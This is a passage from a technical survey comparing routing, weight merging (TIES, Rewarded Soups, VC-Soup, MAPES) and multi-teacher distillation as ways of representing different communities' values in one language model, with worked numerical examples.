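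Nationality is a good enough guide to a user's view on alcohol. In a user base with equal numbers of Indonesians and Swedes, the Pew figures imply that 45% would call drinking unacceptable. A router that gives each user the majority view of their country would be right for 83% of the Indonesians and 93% of the Swedes, or 88% overall, which is above the break-even point of about 75%.

### What CuMA gained on survey questions

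The main test, WorldValuesBench, uses answers to the World Values Survey. The model must predict a person's answer to a multiple-choice question from their profile. Sun and colleagues sampled 500,000 answers and kept about one in eleven for testing. They report accuracy and the earth mover's distance (lower is better), which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

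| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Trained weights, % of base model | Accuracy, % | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 32.4 | 0.397 |
| Untrained model, persona prompt | 0 | 37.1 | 0.311 |
| Joint training, one LoRA adapter | 0.37 | 34.3 | 0.254 |
| Joint training, all weights | 100 | 45.3 | 0.221 |
| HydraLoRA (router sees only the text) | 2.31 | 46.5 | 0.235 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53 | 48.9 | 0.190 |
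| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15 | 50.5 | 0.187 |

CuMA beat full joint fine-tuning by about five points, and by the same margin with Qwen3-8B (50.6% compared with 45.5%). Lack of capacity can't explain full fine-tuning's weaker result, since it could change every weight in the model. Either the groups' examples interfered with each other in training, as Sun and colleagues argue, or the training settings didn't suit full fine-tuning.

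The comparison with a single LoRA adapter is less convincing. The larger CuMA trains about eleven times as many weights as the single adapter. The rank-8 version is a fairer match, because its eight adapters together should be about as large as the single rank-64 adapter, but its router should add roughly three times that many weights. The single adapter also did worse than an untrained model with a persona prompt, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. The learning rate may be the cause, since Sun and colleagues list only one for each base model, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

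If the joint models didn't see the user's profile, the experiment would show only that knowing who is asking helps. According to the appendix, the profile is part of the benchmark's standard prompt, but the paper doesn't confirm this separately for each baseline. The Qwen3-8B scores suggest that the fully fine-tuned model did see it, since that model reached 45.5%, while a version of CuMA without any routing or profile reached only 32.2%. If so, the shared weights had learned to give different people different answers, which the mean-collapse theorem rules out.

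The researchers located the source of the gain through ablations, removing one part of the system at a time. These figures are all for Qwen3-8B.

| Version of CuMA | Accuracy, % | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.6 | 0.188 |
| Router sees only the text | 47.1 | 0.197 |
| Router sees only the text, no load balancing | 45.3 | 0.266 |
| Router sees only the profile, generic prompt | 44.3 | 0.306 |
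| No routing, no profile in the prompt | 32.2 | 0.352 |

Giving the router the profile added 3.6 points of accuracy, even though the profile was already in the prompt, but it made little difference to the match with real distributions. Load balancing, a training term that discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few adapters, improved that match more. With Qwen3-8B, HydraLoRA's distance from the real distributions was 0.279. Sun and colleagues attribute such results to routing by the text alone, but their own text-only router reached 0.197, so most of the difference between HydraLoRA and CuMA must have another cause.

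For the fourth row, the researchers removed both the text from the router's input and the profile from the prompt. Although this changes two things at once, the result still shows that the adapters can carry information about the user, since accuracy was 12 points higher than with neither routing nor profile.

Sun and colleagues also tested a version in which all eight adapters contributed to every token, with weights that still varied by user. Accuracy fell to 48.1%. They conclude that strict separation between adapters is essential, but this blended version beat full joint fine-tuning by 2.5 points.

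For open-ended replies, a GPT-4o judge compared each system with the base model. On the Community Alignment dataset, the best version of CuMA won 78.2% of these comparisons, compared with 68.5% for full fine-tuning. Both systems were trained on rewards from a GPT-4o judge, so the scores partly reflect how well each learned to produce replies that GPT-4o rates highly. Sun and colleagues describe CuMA's performance as "competitive" in the abstract published at the ACL conference in July 2026, but as "state-of-the-art" in another version of the paper.

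### New profiles and people who don't fit theirs

A deployed system will serve people whose profiles weren't in the training data. Sun and colleagues held back some profiles in each of nine cultural clusters and tested CuMA on them. Its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.1%. The jointly trained adapters and the text-only routers fell by 8 to 15 points, and the best of them reached 36.2%. The comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning.

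The new profiles were only unseen combinations of attributes such as age, gender and education within a country, and the model had already trained on other people from the same clusters. Sun and colleagues describe the result as generalising to unseen cultures, but testing that would require holding back whole countries.

The other methods may have fallen steeply because they learned to recognize individuals from their profiles. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict how individuals rate texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people who were already in the training data. The gain came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, so the model was using the profile to identify them. For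 new people, adding the profile barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

WorldValuesBench profiles have eight attributes, so many of them probably match only one person. Sun and colleagues don't report keeping all of a person's answers on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, models could recognise test respondents from their answers in the training data. CuMA's performance dropped only slightly on new profiles, which suggests that it relied on such recognition much less than the other methods did.

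Orlikowski and colleagues' findings are compatible with Suh and colleagues' success because predicting a group and predicting a person are different tasks. A model can correctly predict that 83% of Indonesians disapprove of drinking without being able to identify the ones who don't. A module chosen by demographics can therefore be accurate about a community and still stereotype the person asking. Country and religion may still predict values better than the four attributes in *Beyond Demographics* predict ratings of texts.

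CuMA's human evaluation wouldn't detect this kind of stereotyping. Five researchers judged whether the replies in 100 examples matched the values that the World Values Survey assigns to the user's culture. A reply that fits the national average would pass even if the user disagreed with it. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) instead models several perspectives within each demographic group, then combines them into a distribution for the population.

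All of CuMA's tests supplied a profile, but real users may leave theirs blank or get it wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest inferring demographics automatically. That would fill the gaps, but it would require guessing a person's religion or ethnicity from what they type, possibly without their knowledge. Wrong profiles also make routing less accurate. In the example with answers of 2 and 8, a router that is right 95% of the time with correct profiles would be right only 77% of the time if one profile in five pointed to the wrong group, and the blended answer would then be the better choice overall.

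A false profile is also hard for users to notice, because the answers they get are still fluent. Showing users the profile and letting them edit it would help.

### Routing on stated values and preferences

A system could ask people for their values directly instead of guessing them from demographics, and there is some evidence that this would work better. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The descriptions were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was OpinionQA, where party affiliation predicts political opinions well.

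Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by these descriptions. On OpinionQA and a dataset of toxicity ratings, using eight groups predicted answers about as well as using a separate description for every person. On hate speech and moral judgements, grouping kept much less of the information in the individual descriptions. These results suggest that a handful of modules could be enough on some topics, if developers form the groups from how people answer.

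However, people can't always put their values into words. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compares ways of getting a model to reproduce experts' judgements and finds that the experts' stated criteria often helped less than expected.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *V-RoLoRA*, route on a list of ones and zeros, v, that marks which values a reply should express. The weights on the adapters are

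g = softmax(W E v + b)

where E is a fixed random matrix, and training sets W and b. The weights stay the same for the whole reply, so each combination of values in effect has its own merged model, which the system assembles on request. After ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewards replies in which a separate classifier detects the requested values.

With Qwen3-8B, V-RoLoRA scored 0.548 on a set of arguments for the match between requested and detected values (micro-F1), compared with 0.472 for a single adapter that received the values in its prompt. Without the value-based router, the score fell to 0.481. Micro-F1 gives common values more weight, though. On a version that counts every value equally, V-RoLoRA with Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.334, below the single adapter's 0.406. Wang and colleagues found that the classifier read many replies as expressing one of a few frequent combinations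 of values, regardless of the request, which they attribute to the shortage of rare combinations in the classifier's training data. The reward used to train a routed system can therefore make its replies more alike.

HoE (Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts) lets users set the strength of each preference. In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) start from existing models, each tuned for one objective such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and compress the changes from tuning into LoRA adapters. They merge some of these adapters in advance to cover fixed mixtures, such as half helpfulness and half humour. When a user asks for a new mixture, HoE blends the adapters closest to it, and small trained routers adjust the blend for each token.

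In one example, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy make-up looks clownish. With roughly equal weights on the three objectives, HoE's reply suggests telling the friend that she looks beautiful without make-up. HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 settings on two datasets that none of the compared systems had trained on. However, the objectives are qualities of a reply, and no community supplied them. Users can also set the weight on harmlessness to zero, so a developer who wanted to guarantee a minimum level of safety would have to remove users' control over that objective.

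In the undergraduate thesis *Congressional AI*, Ramji (2024) proposes something closer to true community modules. Each subpopulation would get its own adapter, trained separately on that group's preferences. A prompt that mentions a group would go to that group's adapter, and a general prompt would go to every adapter, so that the reply reflects the whole population. Separate training would also make it possible to trace an answer to the groups whose adapters the router chose. But Ramji's experiments used ten adapters for tasks such as summarising and writing code, and scored each adapter alone on a test of general knowledge. They therefore don't show how well a router would choose between communities.

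## Averaging value-specific adapters into one model

Once a developer has trained one adapter per community, as Ramji proposed, averaging the adapters is the simplest way to avoid using a router. The averaged model is the same size as the base model and takes no longer to run. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for models tuned to different rewards, which are scores that each measure one quality of a model's output.

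### One training run per reward

A developer who wants summaries to be both complete and accurate usually adds up the two rewards, with a weight on each, and trains a model on the total. Trying a different balance means training again. Rame and colleagues instead train one model for each reward, from the same starting point, and average the results:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are all the weights of the two tuned models. The developer chooses λ after training by trying several values on held-out examples, so two training runs cover every balance between the two rewards.

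In the main language test, the researchers tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Varying λ from 0 to 1 produced a curve of trade-offs between the two rewards. They compared it with the curve from models trained separately on many weighted sums of the rewards, measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point (lower is better). Averaging scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit, while separate training, which takes more compute, scored 0.340 and 1.186, so the two methods performed about equally well.

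None of these rewards came from a community. When Rame and colleagues tuned models to be helpful assistants, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed only in how they were built. The closest test to a conflict of tastes tuned an image generator separately on two reward models for beauty, one of them trained partly on manga. An average that gave 10% or 20% of the weight to the manga-influenced generator scored higher than the other generator on the reward that other generator was tuned for. Averaging can therefore improve on a specialist when the two rewards have something in common.

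Whether the result is a shared model depends on who sets λ. If each user sets it, each gets a different merged model, much as with V-RoLoRA. If the developer sets it once, everyone gets the same compromise. Rame and colleagues favour letting each user set it, arguing that no single model can suit everyone. They also worry that personal models could reinforce people's biases, and they favour limits on personalization, perhaps set by models tuned on carefully inspected rewards.

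### Why the average of two models still works

Models tuned from one base keep its ordering of units, as explained earlier, but that alone doesn't guarantee that a point halfway between them is any good. The further condition is linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng define it to mean that no model on the straight line between the two has a noticeably higher loss than the worse of them. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights so little that both models stay in the same low-loss region. The bound from Song and Zheng mentioned earlier limits the extra loss at the midpoint to

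(L / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss curves.

A merged model's behavior is also easier to predict when the weights have moved only a little, because a network's output then changes roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. Averaging the weights therefore comes close to averaging the outputs. Rame and colleagues found that averaging the outputs worked even better, but it requires running both models. In the alcohol example, a smooth, equal merge of two modules that match the survey figures would answer "unacceptable" about 45% of the time if it averaged the probabilities, or 38% if it averaged the scores (logits) from which the model computes them. Neither figure is close to the share in either country.

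*Rewarded soups* rests on a stronger assumption, which the researchers checked in each experiment. For every reward R,

R(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≥ λR(θ₁) + (1 − λ)R(θ₂)

In words, the merged model scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parents' scores. Merging is attractive when the merged model beats that average, as it did with completeness and accuracy. If two communities' rewards are exact opposites, though, a merged model that scores above the average on one would score below it on the other, so merging can at best match the average on both.

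The paper's optimality result also covers only people whose preferences are a weighted sum of the trained rewards. It doesn't cover someone who wants a fixed minimum of safety first and their community's view on everything else. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums cannot express every human preference, though averaging still helped on several image-captioning measures that were not weighted sums of the training rewards.

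### TIES: a vote on every weight

Two adapters can push the same weight in opposite directions, and a plain average then cancels most of both changes. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a three-step method that instead chooses one direction for each weight.

1. Trim: in each model, keep the largest changes from the base model (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and reset the rest to zero.
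2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the sizes of the positive changes and of the negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the chosen sign.

The developer then scales the result and adds it to the base model. Suppose three communities' adapters all keep their changes to a particular weight after trimming.

| Changes to one weight | Plain average | TIES |
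|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.3, −0.5 | +0.07 | +0.35 |
| +0.4, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.07 | −0.90 |

In the first row, the positive changes add up to 0.7 and the negative change has a magnitude of 0.5, so TIES keeps the positive changes and drops the negative one. In the second row, the negative change is larger in magnitude than the two positive changes combined, so TIES keeps it and drops them. The result jumps from +0.35 to about −0.7 as the negative change passes −0.7, while the plain average barely moves.

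This vote weights each adapter by the size of its changes, regardless of how many people it represents. A community of 200 million and a community of 200,000 contribute one adapter each. A community gets more say if its developer trains for longer or at a higher learning rate, or if its values are further from those of the base model. A community that the base model already suits needs only small changes, which lose wherever a larger change opposes them. Doubling the dissenting adapter in the first row, from −0.5 to −1.0, would be enough for it to win the vote. A developer could multiply each adapter by its community's share of the population before the vote, but that would correct only for population size, not for differences in training.

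Each election decides the sign of a single weight, not a position on an issue. A model's answer about alcohol depends on a great many weights, and a community may win on some and lose on others. When Yadav and colleagues reversed the signs of a tuned model's largest changes, its performance fell steadily as the share reversed grew, while reversing the smallest 70% or 80% made little difference. A community outvoted on its largest changes therefore gets the opposite of what it trained for at the weights that matter most.

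The original tests merged models trained for different skills. On eleven language tasks with a 3-billion-weight model, plain averaging scored 58.0, TIES 66.4, separately tuned models 71.4 and joint training 73.1. Taking the signs from the jointly trained model, instead of electing them from the separate models, raised the merged model's score to 72.0, so most of the remaining gap came from choosing the wrong signs. However, getting those signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

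### VC-Soup: removing the disagreements first

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, try to prevent conflict between adapters by changing the data. They train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. For each pair, a reward model for each value scores both replies, and the gap g is the preferred reply's score minus the other's, after putting all the scores on a common scale. With two values, the consistency of the pair is

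VC = (g₁ + g₂) / (√2 × √(g₁² + g₂²))

A pair's consistency is the cosine of the angle between the vector of its two gaps and the direction of equal improvement in both values. Gaps of 1 and 1 give a consistency of 1, gaps of 2 and −1 give 0.32, and gaps of 1 and −1 give 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter in effect keeps only pairs whose preferred reply is better on both values. The researchers then train one LoRA adapter per value on the remaining pairs and average the adapters.

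The VC-Soup experiments used LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, and two datasets. Anthropic-HH has about 160,000 pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and BeaverTails has 10,000 for helpfulness and safety. The baselines included single-value models, training on one value after another, joint training on a weighted sum of the DPO losses, and Rewarded Soups. VC-Soup gave the best trade-offs on both datasets, and GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred its replies to those of every baseline on each value. An ablation on Anthropic-HH separates the effect of the filter from that of the merge. The figures are reward scores, and higher is better.

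| LLaMA2-7B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Tuned for helpfulness, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Tuned for harmlessness, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Those two adapters merged | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Tuned for helpfulness, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Tuned for harmlessness, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| VC-Soup, the filtered adapters merged | 2.199 | 0.568 |

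Most of the improvement comes from filtering the data. A single adapter trained on the filtered helpfulness data, with no merging, beats the ordinary merge on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Merging the two adapters trained on filtered data scores 0.10 higher on helpfulness and 0.45 higher on harmlessness than that single adapter.

In a test that added honesty as a third value, VC-Soup averaged 2.387, compared with 1.423 for joint training and 0.191 for a plain soup. The honesty scores range from about −14 to 4 and dominate the average, so it isn't very meaningful. Joint training did better than VC-Soup on harmlessness, at 0.455 compared with 0.106.

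The filter makes sense for the qualities Xu and colleagues merged, which nearly everyone wants in a reply, but it would affect communities' values differently. If an Indonesian reward model prefers the reply that condemns drinking and a Swedish one prefers the reply that doesn't, the gaps have opposite signs and the pair drops out of both communities' training data. The adapters would learn what the two communities agree on, and the merged model's answers to contested questions would depend largely on the base model's leanings. The adapters would merge smoothly because the disagreement had been filtered out of their training data. The results hint at this effect, since a stricter threshold improved the trade-offs but shortened the range over which λ could move them. Xu and colleagues describe that as a possible loss of diversity.

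### MAPES: weighting each change by a preference gradient

A more elaborate method keeps the conflicting changes until the merge and then estimates which are most valuable. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) start with UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies rated for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assign each pair of replies to the value on which the two replies' ratings differ most, then train a LoRA adapter for each value on 5,457 pairs.

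The merge begins like TIES, with trimming and an election. Kim and Lee then use 128 pairs per value to estimate a preference gradient, the direction in which moving each weight of the base model would make the better replies more likely. A change that goes the same way as its own value's gradient gets up to twice the normal weight in the average. Take the changes of +0.4 and +0.3 that won the election above. If the first fits its gradient perfectly and the second not at all, the result is

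(2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.37

instead of 0.35. The weighting can never reverse an election, so the change of −0.5 still disappears.

After the merge, the researchers train the combined adapter again on all four values, with a distillation term that pulls its output towards the average of the four separate adapters. The whole process takes 15% to 19% more computing than ordinary DPO. The table gives the mean score on five benchmarks that test the four values.

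| Base model | Untuned | Joint training (DPO) | Plain average of the adapters | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 42.9 | 44.5 | 46.2 |

MAPES also beat three other methods that extend DPO to several values, and it led the strongest competitor in each row by 1.7 to 3.6 points. The plain average, a Rewarded Soups baseline made from the same four adapters, beat ordinary joint training on all four models with three quarters as many training steps. This is good evidence for training values separately before combining them.

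The ablations on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the merge rule matters less than the training that follows it. Replacing the rule with TIES lowered the score from 49.0 to 47.3. Without the later training, the score was 35.7, below the untuned model's 41.2, and the win rate on a test of open-ended requests fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The plain average scored 46.4 without that training, possibly because it shrinks changes that the adapters don't share, while the TIES-style rule keeps them at full size and so moves the model further from its base. Ordinary DPO after the merge raised the score to 46.4, the same as the plain average, and the distillation term added the last 2.6 points.

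These four values were again qualities of a good reply, and they don't conflict much. Their gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 and all pointed broadly the same way, so some small change to the base model would improve all four at once. The gradients can agree broadly overall even though at least one differed in sign from the others on about 71% of the weights measured. Two communities with opposite views on a question would probably have gradients pointing in opposite directions on it, and neither VC-Soup nor MAPES tested such a case.

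### More adapters, and adapters from strangers

A system for many communities would have to merge many adapters, and performance falls as the number grows. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, TIES lost almost nothing when it merged two tasks, while plain averaging lost about 10%. Every method got worse as tasks were added, though TIES declined more slowly than its closest rival. The share of weights with conflicting signs also rose as the number of models went from 2 to 11. Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*. They trained adapters at successive stages to name the right AI model for a request, choosing from a large and growing catalogue. TIES was the best of three ways to merge these adapters, but its merged adapter named the right model only 8.9% of the time.

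Developers might also want to merge adapters that others have published. A small community with few examples of its own might borrow from its neighbours' adapters. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested the general idea with 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and 62 target tasks, each with 100 labelled examples.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
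|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 0.467 |
| TIES, 30 public adapters | 0.467 |
| Plain average, 30 public adapters | 0.496 |
| Plain average, all 958 | 0.495 |
| One new adapter trained on the 100 examples | 0.657 |
| New adapter merged with 30 public ones, weights tuned | 0.675 |
| New adapter merged with 30 random ones, weights tuned | 0.672 |

The last two rows show that merging the new adapter with public ones helped a little, but merging it with adapters filled with random numbers helped almost as much. The gain therefore can't have come mainly from anything the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters made the tuning less prone to overfitting. They did find transfer when they merged adapters they had trained themselves on related tasks. When they left out the most relevant of these, the benefit shrank to about the same as with random numbers.

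If values behave like the tasks in the study, a community would gain from a neighbour's adapter only if their values were very similar. However, the study measured success on one target task at a time, whereas a shared model has to preserve what every contributor taught it. Future tests of merged values would benefit from including the study's random-number control.

Merging also doesn't let a model draw new conclusions from what its parts have learned. In *Position*, which calls for a pause in new methods of reusing adapters, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where those spouses live. They then asked where a person's spouse lives. Accuracy stayed below 10% both with plain averaging and with a router that chose adapters token by token, even when they prompted the model to reason step by step. Performance improved only after they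 added a third adapter trained on the answers themselves, and even then not always for smaller models or on questions about invented names.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of this result. Each adapter learns to respond to the internal pattern that its own kind of question produces. A question that needs both facts partly triggers both adapters, and adding their outputs produces a mixture of two separate answers instead of one answer that links the first fact to the second. The proof covers a simplified one-layer model, while the experiments used models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights.

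For communities, the equivalent would be one adapter that has learned which religious group lives in a town and another that has learned what that group doesn't eat. Neither a merged model nor a routed one could reliably work out what to serve a guest from that town. The base model may already have learned such facts about large groups, so the problem would mostly affect small communities that hardly appear in its training data.

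### What a developer can inspect or undo

A developer who merged adapters as a weighted sum and kept the originals can reverse the merge, just as with a single adapter. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that each adapter adds a separate part to a layer's output. Subtracting one community's share, g₁B₁A₁, therefore removes exactly that part, apart from rounding errors. If the merge gave three adapters equal weight, the remaining two still have weights of one third each, so the developer may want to raise them to one half.

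Keeping the adapters also lets the developer investigate a particular answer by rebuilding the merged model without one community's adapter and asking the same question again. If the answer changes, that adapter influenced it. The test can miss shared influence, because when two similar adapters are each enough to produce the answer, removing only one changes nothing.

Subtracting a community's adapter doesn't work with TIES. In the example with changes of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, the merged change was +0.35. If the community behind +0.3 withdraws, TIES chooses the negative sign and the merged change becomes −0.5. The developer can find this result only by merging the remaining original adapters again, which is quick because it requires no training. However, one community's withdrawal can reverse the sign of a merged change for the communities that remain.

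Methods that mix the values before or after the merge are harder still to undo. In VC-Soup, every value's reward model helps choose the training pairs for every adapter, so removing the harmlessness adapter doesn't remove the harmlessness reward model's influence on the helpfulness adapter. With MAPES, the developer would have to repeat the merge and the training that followed it.

Anyone with the base model can subtract it from the merged one to see the total change, but without the original adapters they can't tell what each community contributed. An average change of +0.07 to a weight could come from communities in sharp conflict (+0.4, +0.3 and −0.5) or in near agreement (+0.1, +0.1 and 0). An auditor can still test how the merged model behaves, but can't trace that behaviour to a contributor or remove one contributor's changes. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which presents a way to merge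 several LoRA adapters into a single small one, warns that merging makes it harder to trace behaviour to data sources or adapter providers and complicates safety audits.

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard the original adapters, because with the dimensions used earlier, a rank-8 adapter takes up only 1/256 as much space as the matrix it changes. If a developer keeps the adapters private and publishes only the merged weights, the developer can still undo the merge, but the communities whose values went into it can't.

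## Distilling several models into one

A developer can combine the outputs of several tuned models instead of averaging their weights. In multi-teacher distillation, the tuned models act as teachers, and one student model learns to answer as they would. Afterwards, the developer has to run only the student.

### How several teachers train one student

The developer supplies the prompts, and the teachers write the replies, except in the on-policy form, where the student writes them. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that the on-policy form can cover situations absent from the teachers' recorded replies, but that the student has to keep generating text during training.

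The developer also decides which teacher scores which reply. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), each reply goes to one of four teachers according to the type of task, and each type has a weight in the total loss. In *SMOPD* (2026), every teacher scores every token, and the training target is a weighted mixture of their probabilities:

p = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₘpₘ

Modular Pluralism uses the same formula to average its answers in distributional mode. The developer can change the averaging weights at any time in that system, whereas changing them after distillation requires retraining the student.

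Choosing a teacher model by type of task works well for skills, because a mathematics problem clearly belongs with the mathematics teacher, but it doesn't settle whether an Indonesian or a Swedish teacher should handle a question about alcohol. If the developer assigns that question by the user's country, the same words sometimes go to one teacher and sometimes to the other, and each country's share of the prompts acts as its weight in training.

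### Skill teachers in released models

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed multi-teacher distillation on the student's own replies as an alternative to merging weights. Other developers used the method later that year, with more than ten teachers for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), seven for *Motif 3* (2026) and five for the coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). These teachers specialise in skills such as mathematics, programming and using software tools.

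No published experiment appears to have distilled teachers tuned to different communities into one student. The model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* comes closest to serving a particular community. South Korea's science ministry supported it through a programme for national AI models, and the report presents its method as one that other underserved languages could follow. But its twelve teachers specialise in skills, and none represents a group of Koreans.

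The reports give similar reasons for choosing distillation. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, merging weights often has a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill makes another worse. But distillation may not always be better. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which weight merging recovered most of the gains from multi-teacher distillation, and well-tuned training on recorded replies matched on-policy distillation.

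Distillation can also transfer some teachers' abilities poorly, as *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found. The paper proposes starting the student as an equal merge of the teachers and, during distillation, adding more of the weight changes from teachers whose abilities are lagging in the student. With five domains, this recovered more of the teachers' performance on average than distillation from the same starting point without the added weight changes. A developer with community teachers would need a separate test for each community to notice that the student was lagging on one of them.

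Some topics have no specialist teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for these topics, so that the student doesn't forget what it knew. With community teachers, this method would preserve the earlier model's leanings on every question that no community's material covered.

### When the teachers disagree

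Suppose one community's teacher answers yes to a question 90% of the time and another's answers yes 10% of the time. With equal weights, the target for the student is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A student that matches this target outputs "yes" half the time. If the communities are the same size, that is the right rate for their combined population, but it differs from each community's own rate by 40 percentage points.

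The developer can fix this by labelling each question with a community's name and having only that community's teacher score the reply. The student now has two different inputs, so it can learn to say yes 90% of the time after one label and 10% after the other. If the developer also keeps some unlabelled prompts that both teachers score, the model will say yes 50% of the time when users don't name a community, which matches the whole population.

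This arithmetic assumes that the student learns every target perfectly. The best evidence that a student could come close is Suh and colleagues' single adapter, which learned to distinguish groups named in the prompt, although it learned from survey answers rather than from teacher models.

Without labels, the result also depends on how the developer scores the student. Write p for the target probability of an answer and q for the student's. The two common losses are

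forward: sum of p × log(p / q)

reverse: sum of q × log(q / p)

The forward loss is large when the student rarely gives an answer that the teachers often give, so it pushes the student to cover all their answers. The reverse loss is large when the student often gives an answer that the teachers rarely give, so the student can keep this loss low by giving only a few of their common answers.

For example, suppose one teacher answers yes 98% of the time, no 1% and "undecided" 1%, while the other answers no 98% of the time, yes 1% and undecided 1%. Their equal mixture is 49.5% yes, 49.5% no and 1% undecided. Suppose also that the student is so limited that it can only spread its answers evenly or copy one teacher.

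| Student | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each answer | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Copies one teacher | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward loss is lower for the even spread, which gives "undecided" far more often than either teacher does. This resembles the mean collapse that Sun and colleagues expected from shared models. The reverse loss is lower for a copy of one teacher, so one community gets almost exactly its own model and the other gets nearly the opposite of what it wants. The choice of loss matters most for small students and hard targets, because a student that could match the mixture exactly would have zero loss either way.

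*DeepSeek-V4* gives a different formula, a weighted sum of the student's reverse losses against each teacher separately. The student that minimises this sum averages the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities. For the 90% and 10% teachers, the result is still 50%, but for the alcohol modules it is 38%, the same as when averaging the logits.

With more than two possible answers, this formula favours compromises. Suppose one teacher answers yes 90% of the time, no 1% and "it depends" 9%, while the other answers no 90% of the time, yes 1% and "it depends" 9%. The best student then says "it depends" 32% of the time, because only that answer isn't almost ruled out by either teacher. DeepSeek's report describes the aim as learning from whichever expert suits the task, so this averaging may hardly occur with its skill teachers. With community teachers and no labels, it could directly cause value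 homogenization.

Training can also exaggerate a majority. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. When 60% of the training answers were the Democratic ones, the model sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it sided with either party. All three models they tested exaggerated the majority, but they stayed close to the training proportions when they reasoned before answering. The study trained models directly on answers rather than distilling them, but its results suggest that a community with 40% of the weight could end up with less than 40% of the influence.

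### Why a merge may need examples

Distillation needs prompts, whereas plain averaging and TIES need only the models' weights. *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2025) proves that merging without data can fail badly. For some tasks, given any merging rule that uses no data and any two different models, there are two datasets such that each model is nearly perfect on its own dataset, but the merged model's error on both together is arbitrarily large, even though some other model would be nearly perfect on both. A second theorem covers models actually trained on the two datasets, and in that case the model that succeeds is the one trained on both together.

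A small example in the style of their proof shows why. One model learns to classify points from a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate. Another learns from a positive point at (0, 1) and a negative one at (0, −1), so it uses only the second. The average of the two models classifies a point as positive when its coordinates add up to more than zero.

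Now suppose the first dataset also had a positive point at (2, −5). The first model wouldn't change, because it depends only on the points nearest the boundary and already classifies this one correctly. The merged model therefore wouldn't change either, and it misclassifies the new point, since 2 − 5 is negative. The rule 3x + y > 0 classifies all five points correctly, but the two models' weights don't show that the merged model should favour the first coordinate.

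A community's model could similarly give answers that leave no distinct trace in its weights, and a merge could spoil them. These are worst cases, and Xu and colleagues point out that merging without data often works well in practice. Both theorems also assume that some model can satisfy both datasets. If two communities want opposite answers to the same prompt, no model can satisfy both, and more data won't help unless the prompt includes something that distinguishes the communities.

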